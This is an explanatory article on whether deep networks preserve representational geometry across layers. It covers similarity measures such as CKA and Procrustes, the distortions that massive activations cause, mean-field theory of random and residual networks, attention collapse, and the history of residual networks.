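# Whether deep networks preserve representational geometry across layers, and whether this aids interpretability

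## What it means to preserve geometry, and how it is measured

A deep neural network applies many simple functions, called layers, one after another. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The list a layer outputs for a given input is that input's representation at that layer (many papers say "hidden state"). A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so a thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points at every layer. The distances, angles and directions among these points make up the layer's representational geometry.

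Every layer moves the points, and a fair amount of research examines how much of their arrangement survives and which design choices help preserve it. This matters partly for interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network is doing from its internal numbers. A researcher may find that one direction at layer 10 stands for "this text is French". That finding is much more useful if the direction means the same thing at layers 11 and 30 than if every layer reshuffles its directions and the researcher has to start again each time. Whether the geometry is stable is a separate question from whether stability brings this benefit or makes networks better at their tasks. Stability can also be defined in several ways, which can contradict one another.

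### Layers, residual connections and the residual stream

In the plainest design a layer replaces its input outright: $h_{l+1} = f_l(h_l)$, with $h_l$ the representation after layer $l$. Nothing then ties the third coordinate at one layer to the third coordinate at the next. Many modern networks instead use a residual connection, which adds the layer's input back to its output:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

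The layer now contributes only an update, $f_l(h_l)$, to something that was already there.

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a starting vector for each one, the embedding, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they read from, so the state after $L$ layers is a sum:

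$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(h_l)$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it.

Pre-norm, the common transformer design, also rescales a copy of the stream to a standard size before passing it to each attention and MLP layer. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) writes the block as $h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h))$ followed by $h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{mlp}(\mathrm{LN}(h))$, where LN is the rescaling. The stream itself is not rescaled, so it can keep growing, and in some models a very large value in one coordinate stays almost unchanged for thirty layers.

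A residual connection does not guarantee that a layer preserves geometry. If the update is small, $h_{l+1}$ is close to $h_l$ and the cloud hardly moves, but nothing in the equation keeps the update small. For example, the update $f(h) = g(h) - h$ cancels the input and leaves $g(h)$, the output of a plain layer with no residual connection. Preservation therefore has to be measured, which first requires deciding which geometries count as the same.

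### Four strengths of preservation

Let $X$ be the table of representations at one layer, with a row for each of $n$ inputs and a column for each coordinate, and let $Y$ be the corresponding table at another layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sorts more than thirty measures of similarity between $X$ and $Y$ by the transformations that leave the score unchanged: reordering coordinates, rotating, rescaling, shifting, and applying any invertible linear map. This is the right way to sort them, because a measure cannot detect a transformation that doesn't change its score.

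The strictest demand is that every point stay where it was, or at least keep its direction from the origin. Mean cosine similarity measures this. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, computes it for a pair of layers as

$$S_{\cos} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two representations of input $i$. Cosine similarity ignores the length of each vector, and each vector may grow or shrink by its own factor. It works on the raw vectors, without subtracting their mean, so a large offset that all inputs share pushes the score up.

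A weaker demand is that the cloud keep its shape, while the whole of it may turn, flip over or grow. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. Instead of comparing coordinates, they take the dot product of every pair of inputs at one layer, which fills an $n \times n$ table $XX^\top$, do the same at the other layer, and compare the two tables. After subtracting the mean of every column of $X$ and $Y$, the linear version comes to

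$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, offers a handy reading: the score is the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. It runs from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 exactly when one cloud is a rotated (or reflected), shifted and rescaled copy of the other.

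Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is an older, related method from neuroscience. The researcher chooses a similarity or distance measure, fills a table $S$ at each layer with its value for every pair of inputs, and compares the entries below the diagonal in two layers' tables, $\mathrm{RSA} = s_{\text{out}}(v(S_X), v(S_Y))$, where $v$ lists those entries and $s_{\text{out}}$ is usually a correlation coefficient. The differences RSA ignores depend on both the chosen measure and $s_{\text{out}}$, so two papers that report "RSA" may have measured different things.

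Orthogonal Procrustes attacks the same question head-on. It searches for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings one cloud as near as possible to the other:

$$\min_Q \lVert XQ - Y\rVert_F = \left(\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The raw distance depends on scale, but dividing both tables by their norms first removes this dependence, and $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_* / (\lVert X\rVert_F \lVert Y\rVert_F)$ then serves as a similarity between 0 and 1. Unlike CKA, the Procrustes method also gives the rotation itself, which can be used in later analysis. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a high linear CKA implies a high scaled Procrustes similarity.

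CKA is not a distance, and its scores do not add up along a path of layers. *Neural Networks as Paths Through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2022) treats each layer as a step and therefore uses angular CKA, the arccosine of the score. Angular CKA obeys the triangle inequality, so the angle between two layers is never larger than the sum of the angles of the steps between them. High CKA between neighbouring layers does not by itself mean that the first layer resembles the last. A CKA of 0.99 is an angle of about 8 degrees, and a dozen such steps in one direction reach 90 degrees, where CKA is zero.

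A still weaker demand lets $Y$ be any linear transformation of $X$, so that directions may stretch by different amounts and right angles need not stay right. Linear regression tests it by predicting one table from the other and reporting the share of variance explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert X - YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

The score can depend on which layer predicts the other. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats both layers alike. It finds a direction $w$ at one layer and a direction $v$ at the other such that $Xw$ and $Yv$ correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each with projections uncorrelated with those of the earlier pairs. The CCA score is the average of the correlations, $\bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i \rho_i$, where $p$ is the width of the narrower layer.

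The argument for a similarity measure that ignores invertible linear maps is that the network can undo them. The next layer usually begins by multiplying its input $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, and $(XA)(A^{-1}W)$ equals $XW$ for any invertible $A$. Kornblith and colleagues reply that such maps do affect training, since gradient descent learns first along the directions with most variance. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, is itself an invertible linear map and changes how a network behaves. Kornblith and colleagues also prove that when a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, any measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score for every full-rank representation, because some linear map carries any full-rank arrangement of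 the points onto any other. For a language model with 4,096 coordinates, a perfect linear fit on 2,000 texts is therefore no evidence that two representations have similar geometry.

The loosest demand concerns only who is near whom. Neighbour overlap finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each input at both layers, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and averages the shared fraction:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{|N_X(i)\cup N_Y(i)|}$$

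A measure based on sets of neighbours ignores any distortion that leaves those sets unchanged, including changes in the distances between far-off points. Persistent homology describes how the cloud of points is connected overall. In its simplest version, one joins all pairs of points closer than some threshold, fills in every triangle whose three sides are present, counts the remaining holes, and records the range of thresholds over which each hole stays open. The Geometry Score, which Klabunde and colleagues include in their survey, uses these records to compare layers. It calculates the share of thresholds with zero holes, one hole, two holes and so on for each layer, then sums the squared differences between the layers.

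### Four points

A square is enough to make the measures disagree. Take the inputs at (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0) and (0,−1), and two possible next layers.

The first rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so the cosine between each vector and its rotated version is 0. The shape has not changed. $X^\top X$ is twice the identity matrix and $Y^\top X$ is twice a rotation matrix, so CKA is $8/(\sqrt{8}\cdot\sqrt{8}) = 1$.

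The second layer multiplies the first coordinate by three, giving (3,0), (0,1), (−3,0) and (0,−1). Each vector keeps its direction, so its cosine with the original is 1, but the square has become a long diamond. The diagonal entries of $Y^\top X$ are 6 and 2, and their squares sum to 40, so CKA is $40/(\sqrt{8}\cdot\sqrt{328})$, or about 0.78.

| Measure | Rotated by 90° | Stretched threefold |
|---|---|---|
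| Mean cosine similarity | 0 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| RSA on angles | 1 | 1 |
| RSA on distances, rank correlation | 1 | 0 |
| Procrustes similarity (scaled) | 1 | 0.89 |
| Linear fit, $R^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=2$, by distance | 1 | 0.67 |
| Holes (one in the original) | 1 | 0 |

The two RSA rows differ only in whether the researcher filled the table with angles or distances. The stretch preserves all angles between the four points, so the correlation for angles is 1. The square had four sides of 1.41 and two diagonals of 2, while the diamond has four sides of 3.16 and diagonals of 6 and 2. The rank correlation between those two lists of distances is exactly zero.

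The bottom rows show that meeting a stricter one of the four demands does not guarantee meeting the looser ones. An invertible linear map is smooth and reversible, so it preserves the topology of a continuous shape, yet here the hole disappears. In the square, thresholds between 1.41 and 2 join the sides but not the diagonals, so the ring stays open. In the diamond, the short diagonal joins first, so no hole ever appears. Neighbour overlap drops for the same reason, because the point nearest to (0,1) is now (0,−1), which was previously the farthest.

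Cosine similarity can show total change where CKA shows none, and vice versa. The claim that a network "preserves geometry" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies a measure.

### When a few large numbers decide the score

Real representations bring another difficulty, which is that their coordinates are wildly unequal. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite linear CKA in terms of principal components, the directions of greatest variance in each cloud. If $\lambda^X_i$ is proportional to the variance of $X$ along its $i$-th component and $u^X_i$ is the pattern of that component over the inputs, then

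$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\,\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}}$$

CKA weights each match between two layers' components by the product of their variances. Suppose two layers share one component with variance 100, and each also has a thousand components with variance 1 that are unrelated to the other layer's. The unrelated components lower CKA only from 1 to 10,000/11,000, or about 0.91.

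Kornblith and colleagues consider this weighting an advantage because networks trained from different random starting weights end up with similar large components, which makes those components look like signal. But small components can matter too. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) cite an experiment in which Ding and colleagues deleted low-variance components from a representation. A simple classifier trained on what remained did significantly worse, but CKA barely changed.

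Dominant components can also create patterns that look like effects of depth. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, 2021) maps CKA between all pairs of layers in image classifiers. In very wide or very deep networks, a large block of consecutive layers appears nearly identical because they pass along the dominant principal components. Later work, which Davari and colleagues cite, traced these blocks to a few dominant images.

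The main result of Davari and colleagues runs in the opposite direction. They take a cloud $X$, leave a fraction $\rho \le 1/2$ of the points $S$ in place, and slide the rest a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the altered cloud tends to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \mathrm{mean}(S)\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

with $D$ an estimate of how many dimensions the cloud really fills. The result also covers the case of a single displaced point. The first factor is then roughly one over the number of inputs, and the score falls to almost nothing although every other point has stayed put.

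They then tried it on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Using the last hidden layer's representations of 10,000 training images, they moved a subset of the points in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA between the original and shifted representations dropped to near 0, while the same linear classifier still labelled both with over 90% accuracy. In another experiment, they retrained a network to produce CKA maps of their choosing. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they raised the similarity between all layers, and to 85.4% when they lowered it. They also produced maps resembling a Christmas tree and a goblin, with a similar loss of accuracy. They do not conclude that CKA is useless, and they note that some of these distortions may not come up in many applications.

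Something very similar occurs in language models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, these entries occur in two fixed coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. They appear abruptly at layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30, and fade in the last layers. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace their onset to a single coordinate in the input of one feed-forward network. The large entries appear once that coordinate's value passes a threshold.

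Two very large coordinates can keep cosine similarity high even when all the others change. Suppose a token has coordinates of 2,557 and −1,507, the average values Sun and colleagues report for the two largest, and its other 4,094 coordinates have magnitude 0.5. If all 4,094 change sign, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is still 0.9998. For such a token, high cosine similarity between layers 2 and 30 shows only that the two largest coordinates barely changed.

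CKA can be misleading when each row of the table is a token. An extreme point pushes the score towards 1 if it is present at both layers, whatever the other tokens do, and towards 0 if it is present at only one. The score should therefore break sharply at layer 2 and then plateau smoothly, whether or not the rest of the stream changes in the same way. Subtracting the column mean helps when each row comes from the same position in a different text, because the spikes are nearly constant, but it does not remove them completely. The largest spike in LLaMA2-7B has a standard deviation of 141, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for ordinary coordinates.

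Gahtan and colleagues try three controls on sixteen language models. One uses the vector of the first token after the start of the text instead of the average over all tokens. Another scales every token's vector to length 1 before averaging, so that no token outweighs the others. The third removes the top one or three principal components at each layer before computing CKA. The first token's vector reaches about 310 times the usual length in Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.5 times in OLMo-2-7B, so some models need the controls much more than others. On the default measurement, Gemma-3-12b's layers seemed unusually unlike one another, but each control made its results similar to those of the other models. Because a top component may carry real content and a single token is a noisy measure of a whole text, Gahtan and colleagues use the controls to test how fragile a result is and keep the plain average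 as their standard.

CKA also depends on sample size. For two unrelated Gaussian clouds with $n$ inputs and $d$ coordinates, the expected CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. Gahtan and colleagues measured 0.093 for 10,000 random states of width 1,024, which matches the formula. With as many coordinates as inputs, noise would score near 0.5. Klabunde and colleagues recommend a debiased version of the estimator, especially when coordinates outnumber inputs. Number formats can also interfere with the measurement. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activation spikes in Gemma-3 exceed 65,536, which is beyond the range of the 16-bit format float16, so they turn into infinities.

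None of this changes CKA's invariance to rotation, which is by design. Addressing that requires a second measure alongside CKA, and Davari and colleagues suggest Procrustes, among others. Some recent work does this. For example, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports CKA, Procrustes and neighbour overlap together.

### What "aids interpretability" could mean

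Even a well-controlled score does not show that we understand the network better. Klabunde and colleagues stress that similar representations can lead to different outputs, and different representations to similar ones. The claim that stable geometry aids interpretability needs to be made falsifiable, and there are at least three ways to do that.

One way to measure this is to test whether a single readout works at many layers. A readout is a fixed rule that turns a representation into an answer, such as a linear classifier that detects French. The test applies a classifier trained at layer 10 to layer 20 without changing it, then compares it with a classifier trained at layer 20. If the second classifier succeeds where the first fails, the information is still there, but the coordinate frame, the set of directions that encode it, has changed. The logit lens is a test of this kind that uses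 a language model's own output step as the readout for earlier layers.

CKA predicts the result of this test poorly. In the square, the rule "is the first coordinate positive?" separates (1,0) from (−1,0). After the rotation, CKA is 1, but the rule fails because both points have a first coordinate of 0. After the stretch, the rule still works perfectly, although CKA is 0.78. The CIFAR-10 experiment shows a similar mismatch on real data, with CKA near 0 even though the old classifier still works. Cosine similarity suits this test better, but a readout may depend on small coordinates that barely affect the cosine.

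Another test is whether features can be followed from layer to layer. A feature is a direction that stands for one recognisable property of the input. The test counts how many features at layer 10, for example, have a partner at layer 11 that responds to the same inputs, and how many layers these matches last. A partner may point in the same direction, or in a new direction that can be found only after aligning the two layers. Both count as following the feature, but only the first shows that the layers share a coordinate frame. An overall similarity score cannot replace this test. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses CKA to compare language models trained from different random starts, warns that CKA does not identify which specific features they share. Two layers could score 0.95 and still differ in the one small feature a safety researcher cares about.

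The most demanding test is whether interventions have predictable effects. If we add a small vector $\delta$ to the representation at one layer, the representation at the next layer changes, to first order, by $(I + J)\delta$, where $I$ is the identity and $J$ is the Jacobian of the layer's update. If $J\delta$ is small compared with $\delta$, the change is almost the same at the next layer, and someone who knows what the direction means can predict its effect before running the model. The test is whether that prediction beats a sensible baseline.

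Sun and colleagues suspected that massive activations act as constants and carry no information about the particular text. If so, replacing each of these spikes with its average should do no harm, while deleting it might do a lot. They tried both in LLaMA2-7B at layer 2, where the spikes first appear. When they replaced the spikes with their averages, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) stayed at 5.47 on a set of Wikipedia articles, and mean accuracy on five question-answering tests went from 68.95% to 68.94%. When they set the spikes to zero, perplexity became infinite and accuracy fell to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries had no effect. The size of an entry was therefore a poor guide to how much information it carries about the text. It is reasonable to leave the spikes out when computing a similarity score, even though removing them from the running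 model ruins its performance.

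## How untrained networks lose geometry and what residual connections change

Before training, a network's weights are random. Even a random network rearranges its inputs, and for simple designs researchers can calculate how much of the inputs' geometry each layer preserves. The result is a baseline for trained networks, and it shows how much residual connections affect that geometry before any training.

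### Two inputs in a plain network

In a wide, untrained network without residual connections, each layer multiplies its input by a random matrix and then applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. ReLU distorts the representation's shape. The matrix hardly changes that shape, even though it puts the representation in an entirely new coordinate frame, because averaging over many random weights nearly preserves dot products.

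Suppose two inputs are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. For each coordinate of the next layer, the matrix produces two independent Gaussian numbers, one per input, and their product averages zero. After ReLU neither number can be negative, so the average product is positive. If the Gaussians have variance 1, each number has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and mean square $1/2$ after ReLU. The average product is therefore $1/(2\pi)$, and the new cosine is $\frac{1/(2\pi)}{1/2} = 1/\pi$, or about 0.32.

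For any starting cosine $c$, the same kind of average gives

$$k(c) = \frac{\sqrt{1-c^2} + c\,(\pi - \arccos c)}{\pi} = c + \frac{\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta}{\pi}, \qquad \theta = \arccos c$$

The last fraction is positive at every angle $\theta$ above zero, so each layer brings every pair of inputs closer in direction. A cosine that starts at 0 rises to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 over three layers, and after 100 layers the angle is about 5 degrees. Weights with variance $2/N$, where $N$ is the width, compensate for ReLU halving the squared length, so vectors keep their length and distances shrink along with the angles.

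CKA can miss this collapse. If many inputs start at right angles to one another, then at any given layer every pair has the same cosine. The cloud of representations contracts around a common direction without changing shape. Because CKA subtracts the mean and ignores scale, it stays at 1 in a wide enough network.

Now add a residual connection. Let the branch produce an update whose squared length is $a^2$ times that of its input, and let the branch end in a fresh random matrix. The updates are then nearly at right angles to the vectors they join, so the cross terms in the dot product vanish and

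$$c_{l+1} = \frac{c_l + a^2\,k(c_l)}{1+a^2}$$

With $a^2 = 0.1$, the first block raises the cosine from 0 to only 0.03. Each block changes the cosine by $a^2/(1+a^2)$, or one eleventh, of the amount a plain layer would change it from the same value.

| Cosine after this many layers or blocks | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU layers | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.996 |
| Residual blocks, $a^2 = 0.1$ | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

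A hundred residual blocks lose about as much geometry as eight plain layers, so residual connections slow the loss but don't stop it. Scaling down the residual branch as the network gets deeper keeps the loss from building up with depth. If each branch's output is multiplied by $a$, with $a^2 = 1/L$ for a network of $L$ blocks, two perpendicular inputs end at a cosine of about 0.25 however large $L$ is.

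Representations also gradually lose their original coordinate frame. After one block with $a^2 = 0.1$, an input's representation has a cosine of 0.95 with its value before the block. After fifty such blocks, the random updates accumulate and the cosine with its starting value drops to 0.09.

### Ordered and chaotic phases

ReLU without biases is one case of a more general theory. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied plain random networks whose weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$ and whose biases, the constants added to each coordinate, have variance $\sigma_b^2$. They used mean-field theory, which replaces averages over the coordinates of a very wide layer with their expected values. If $q_l$ is the mean squared coordinate at layer $l$, before the nonlinear function $\phi$ acts on it, then

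$$q_{l+1} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\sqrt{q_l}\,z)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2$$

with $z$ a standard Gaussian. For $\phi = \tanh$, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, $q$ often settles at a fixed value $q^*$ within four layers. The cosine between two inputs takes about twenty. Its final value depends on

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\right]$$

which is the factor by which one layer multiplies a small squared distance.

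When $\chi_1 < 1$, the network is in the ordered phase, where nearby inputs move closer together and the cosine between any two inputs tends to 1. When $\chi_1 > 1$, it is in the chaotic phase, where nearby inputs separate until their cosine reaches a fixed value below 1. This value is the same for every pair, so in both phases a deep enough network erases the original arrangement. Poole and colleagues passed a circle of inputs through random tanh networks 1,000 units wide. As their equations predict, the circle contracted when the weights were small and became a tangled curve within ten layers when they were large.

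Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, worked out how fast this happens. The gap between the cosine and its final value shrinks with depth $l$ like $e^{-l/\xi}$, where $\xi$ is a depth scale that equals $-1/\ln\chi_1$ in the ordered phase. At $\chi_1 = 0.9$, $\xi$ is about 9.5 layers, and it grows without limit as $\chi_1$ approaches 1, the boundary called the edge of chaos. During backpropagation, each layer multiplies the squared gradient by $\chi_1$, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one.

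They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Training worked up to a depth of about $6\xi$, or 57 layers in the example, though they had no explanation for the factor of six. Since $\chi_1$ controls both the geometry and the gradients, this alone does not show that geometry matters. Dropout, which zeroes random coordinates during training, let them separate the two because near the edge of chaos it keeps the size of the gradients stable but destroys the correlation between inputs. Trainable depth followed the correlation, stopping at about 100 layers even when only 1% of coordinates were dropped. For plain networks, this is good evidence that some geometry has to survive at the start for gradient descent to work at all. The experiment was not designed to compare final accuracy and provides little evidence about it.

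The edge of chaos does not keep all distances either. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives the recursion for a smooth $\phi$ on that line. If two inputs start with cosine $1-\varepsilon_0$, then after $l$ layers

$$1 - c_l = \frac{\varepsilon_0}{1+\kappa\,\varepsilon_0\,l}$$

where $\kappa$ measures the curvature of $\phi$. At large depth this tends to $1/(\kappa l)$ whatever $\varepsilon_0$ was. Only a linear network, with $\kappa = 0$, keeps distances exactly. For ReLU the edge of chaos is a single point, with no biases and weight variance $2/N$. The plain row of the table above is therefore a ReLU network at its best setting.

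Real networks also have finite width, which makes each layer's stretch factor random. Caesar's example is a layer that multiplies a squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean factor is 1, but a typical network loses about 1% of the squared distance every two layers, since $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$. At width 64, a tanh network on the theoretical edge therefore loses distances and gradients that it should keep according to infinite-width theory. Over 96 layers, the median squared gradient falls to 0.08 of its starting value. A slightly larger weight variance raises that fraction to 0.83.

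### Residual networks at initialisation

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, extended the theory to fully connected networks with residual connections. With tanh, the cosine between two inputs still converges to a limit that does not depend on the inputs, but the gap between the cosine and this limit shrinks as a power of depth, $l^{-\delta}$ with $\delta$ between 0.36 and 0.5, instead of exponentially. At $\delta = 0.36$, a tenfold increase in depth reduces the gap by a factor of 2.3. At the depths used in practice, the cosine is still well away from its limit.

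Residual connections help ReLU networks in a different way. Yang and Schoenholz prove that the cosine in a residual ReLU network approaches 1 with a gap that shrinks as $l^{-2}$. The gap shrinks at the same rate in a plain ReLU network at its edge of chaos, because for small angles the recursion adds about $1/(3\pi)$ to $1/\theta$ at every layer. A residual block adds $a^2/(1+a^2)$ times as much. The residual connection therefore changes the constant but not the exponent, though the constant matters a great deal in practice. With $a^2 = 0.1$, the gap at large depth is about 121 times wider than in the plain network.

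Yang and Schoenholz also trained grids of residual networks on MNIST to see which property of the random network predicted test accuracy. For tanh it was how much the gradients exploded. For ReLU it was the distance between the representations of two inputs. This distance grows with depth even as the angle between them shrinks, because the vectors get longer, and accuracy was best just below the depth at which the numbers overflowed. The cosine of the angle did not predict performance in any of their experiments. Once residual connections have removed the exponential collapse, keeping angles closer to their original values therefore seems to bring no further gain, at least on this easy task and in networks without convolutions or batch normalisation. They also found that the best weight variance depends on depth, with deeper tanh networks needing much smaller weights.

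### Tokens that become identical

Transformers can also lose geometry through attention. An attention head replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, then multiplies the result by a matrix. Different averages of the same points tend to lie closer together than the points themselves, so repeated averaging pushes the tokens' vectors towards the same vector.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast this can go in a network made only of attention layers, with no residual connections and no MLPs. Let $r$ be the size of what remains after subtracting from every token the single vector that best fits them all. For one head, they show that

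$$r_{l+1} \le \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d}}\; r_l^{\,3}$$

where $\beta$ bounds the size of the weights and $d$ is the width of the vectors the head compares. The cube arises because the head computes its averaging weights from pairs of tokens. When the tokens differ by about $r$, the weights that two tokens receive differ by about $r^2$, and these weights multiply differences of size $r$. If the constant in front is 1 and $r$ starts at 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125, then 0.002, then below one hundred-millionth. This is much faster than repeated averaging with fixed weights, which reduces $r$ by a roughly constant factor each time.

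The bound guarantees collapse only for small weights and tokens that start out fairly similar, but Dong and colleagues observed collapse more widely. They removed the residual connections from three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, and fed them 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The tokens converged rapidly in all three models, before and after training. In theory, an MLP can slow the collapse by stretching small differences between tokens. The MLPs in these models did not seem to help, although Dong and colleagues warn that removing the residual connections gives a trained MLP inputs unlike any from its training.

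With residual connections, a token's vector can bypass any layer, and one path through the network bypasses all of them and delivers the original embedding to the end. This is the intuition for why residual connections prevent collapse, but the proof shows only that infinitely many weight settings avoid it. The simplest of these sets the attention layers' output to zero, so that they do nothing. Dong and colleagues left finding a useful general guarantee as an open problem. The evidence that residual connections protect real transformers comes mainly from the experiment.

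### Where residual connections came from

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced residual networks to address a different problem, which was that plain image classifiers got worse when they had more layers. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain 34-layer network had an error of 28.5%, against 27.9% for one with 18 layers. Overfitting could not explain this, because the deeper network also did worse on its training images. In principle, it could have matched the shallower network by having the same layers plus extra ones that passed their input along unchanged, but gradient descent did not find that solution.

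He et al. therefore built the identity into the architecture, so that a layer with nothing useful to add only has to output zero. The 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's hardly changed. They doubted that vanishing gradients had caused the original problem, since batch normalisation kept the plain networks' gradients at a healthy size. They also found that each layer changed the signal less in deeper residual networks, which resembles the $a^2 = 1/L$ rule, though here it resulted from training.

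The original residual networks still applied ReLU after each addition, so the path from input to output was not a pure identity. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He et al., 2016) tested how much this path matters. If the shortcut multiplies its input by $\lambda$ at every block, the original signal has weight $\lambda^L$ after $L$ blocks, which is less than $10^{-16}$ for $\lambda = 0.5$ and 54 blocks. In a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, halving both the shortcut and the branch raised the error from 6.6% to 12.4%. Putting a learned linear map on the shortcut gave 12.2%, even though the map could in principle have learned the identity. Training error also rose, so the problem was in optimisation.

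A branch that ended in ReLU also did worse, at 7.8% error. Such a branch can only add non-negative numbers, so the signal can only grow. It also breaks the residual recursion's assumption that cross terms cancel, since non-negative updates share a direction. The best version moved normalisation and ReLU to the start of the branch and left the shortcut untouched, much like today's pre-norm transformers. In a 1,001-layer network, this cut the error from 7.6% to 4.9%.

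### Many short paths, or one estimate that improves

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested how much the layers of trained networks depend on one another. They deleted single blocks from a 110-layer residual network, leaving the shortcut in place. Most deletions had no noticeable effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy, though deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution lowered it modestly. Deleting any layer of VGG, an older design without residual connections, reduced accuracy to chance. Researchers later repeated the block-deletion test on language models.

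Removing more blocks raised the error smoothly. With 10 of the 54 blocks removed, the error was around 20%, compared with about 6% for an intact network, and with 20 removed, performance dropped severely. Swapping blocks also raised the error gradually, even though it placed some late operations before early ones.

Veit and colleagues explain this by expanding the network into paths. The signal can go through the branch at each block or skip it, which makes $2^{54}$ paths from input to output. Path lengths follow a binomial distribution, so most paths go through about half the blocks, or 55 of the 110 layers. Deleting one block removes half of the paths and leaves the others intact. On this reading, a residual network resembles an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined, so losing some paths does little harm.

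Most of those paths contribute little to training. The gradient along a path shrinks roughly exponentially with its length, and counting all paths of each length, nearly all of the gradient comes from those 10 to 34 layers long, which make up 0.45% of all paths. To check this, Veit and colleagues trained a network using 23 random blocks at each step, which left only short paths active. It reached 5.96% error, compared with 6.10% for full training.

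The paths are less separate than those of a real ensemble. The second block computes $f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))$, which does not split into one term for each path unless $f_2$ is linear. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) raises the related objection that the ensemble reading does not explain how a layer can still work when the layers before it change. The paper proposes that blocks of the same width, which it calls a stage, all work on the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate of each feature, and later blocks refine it. If a block is removed, the next one receives a slightly worse estimate in a format it can already use.

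On this reading, a coordinate keeps its meaning throughout a stage. Greff and colleagues tested one consequence, which is that if every block estimates the same final value, its average error should be zero. In a 50-layer network run on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, the average error was close to zero in three of the four stages, and the spread of the errors narrowed from block to block. The test is weak, however, because if the stage's last output stands in for the final value, a sequence of random steps with mean zero would also pass. Its average error would be zero, and the spread would narrow because fewer steps remain after each block.

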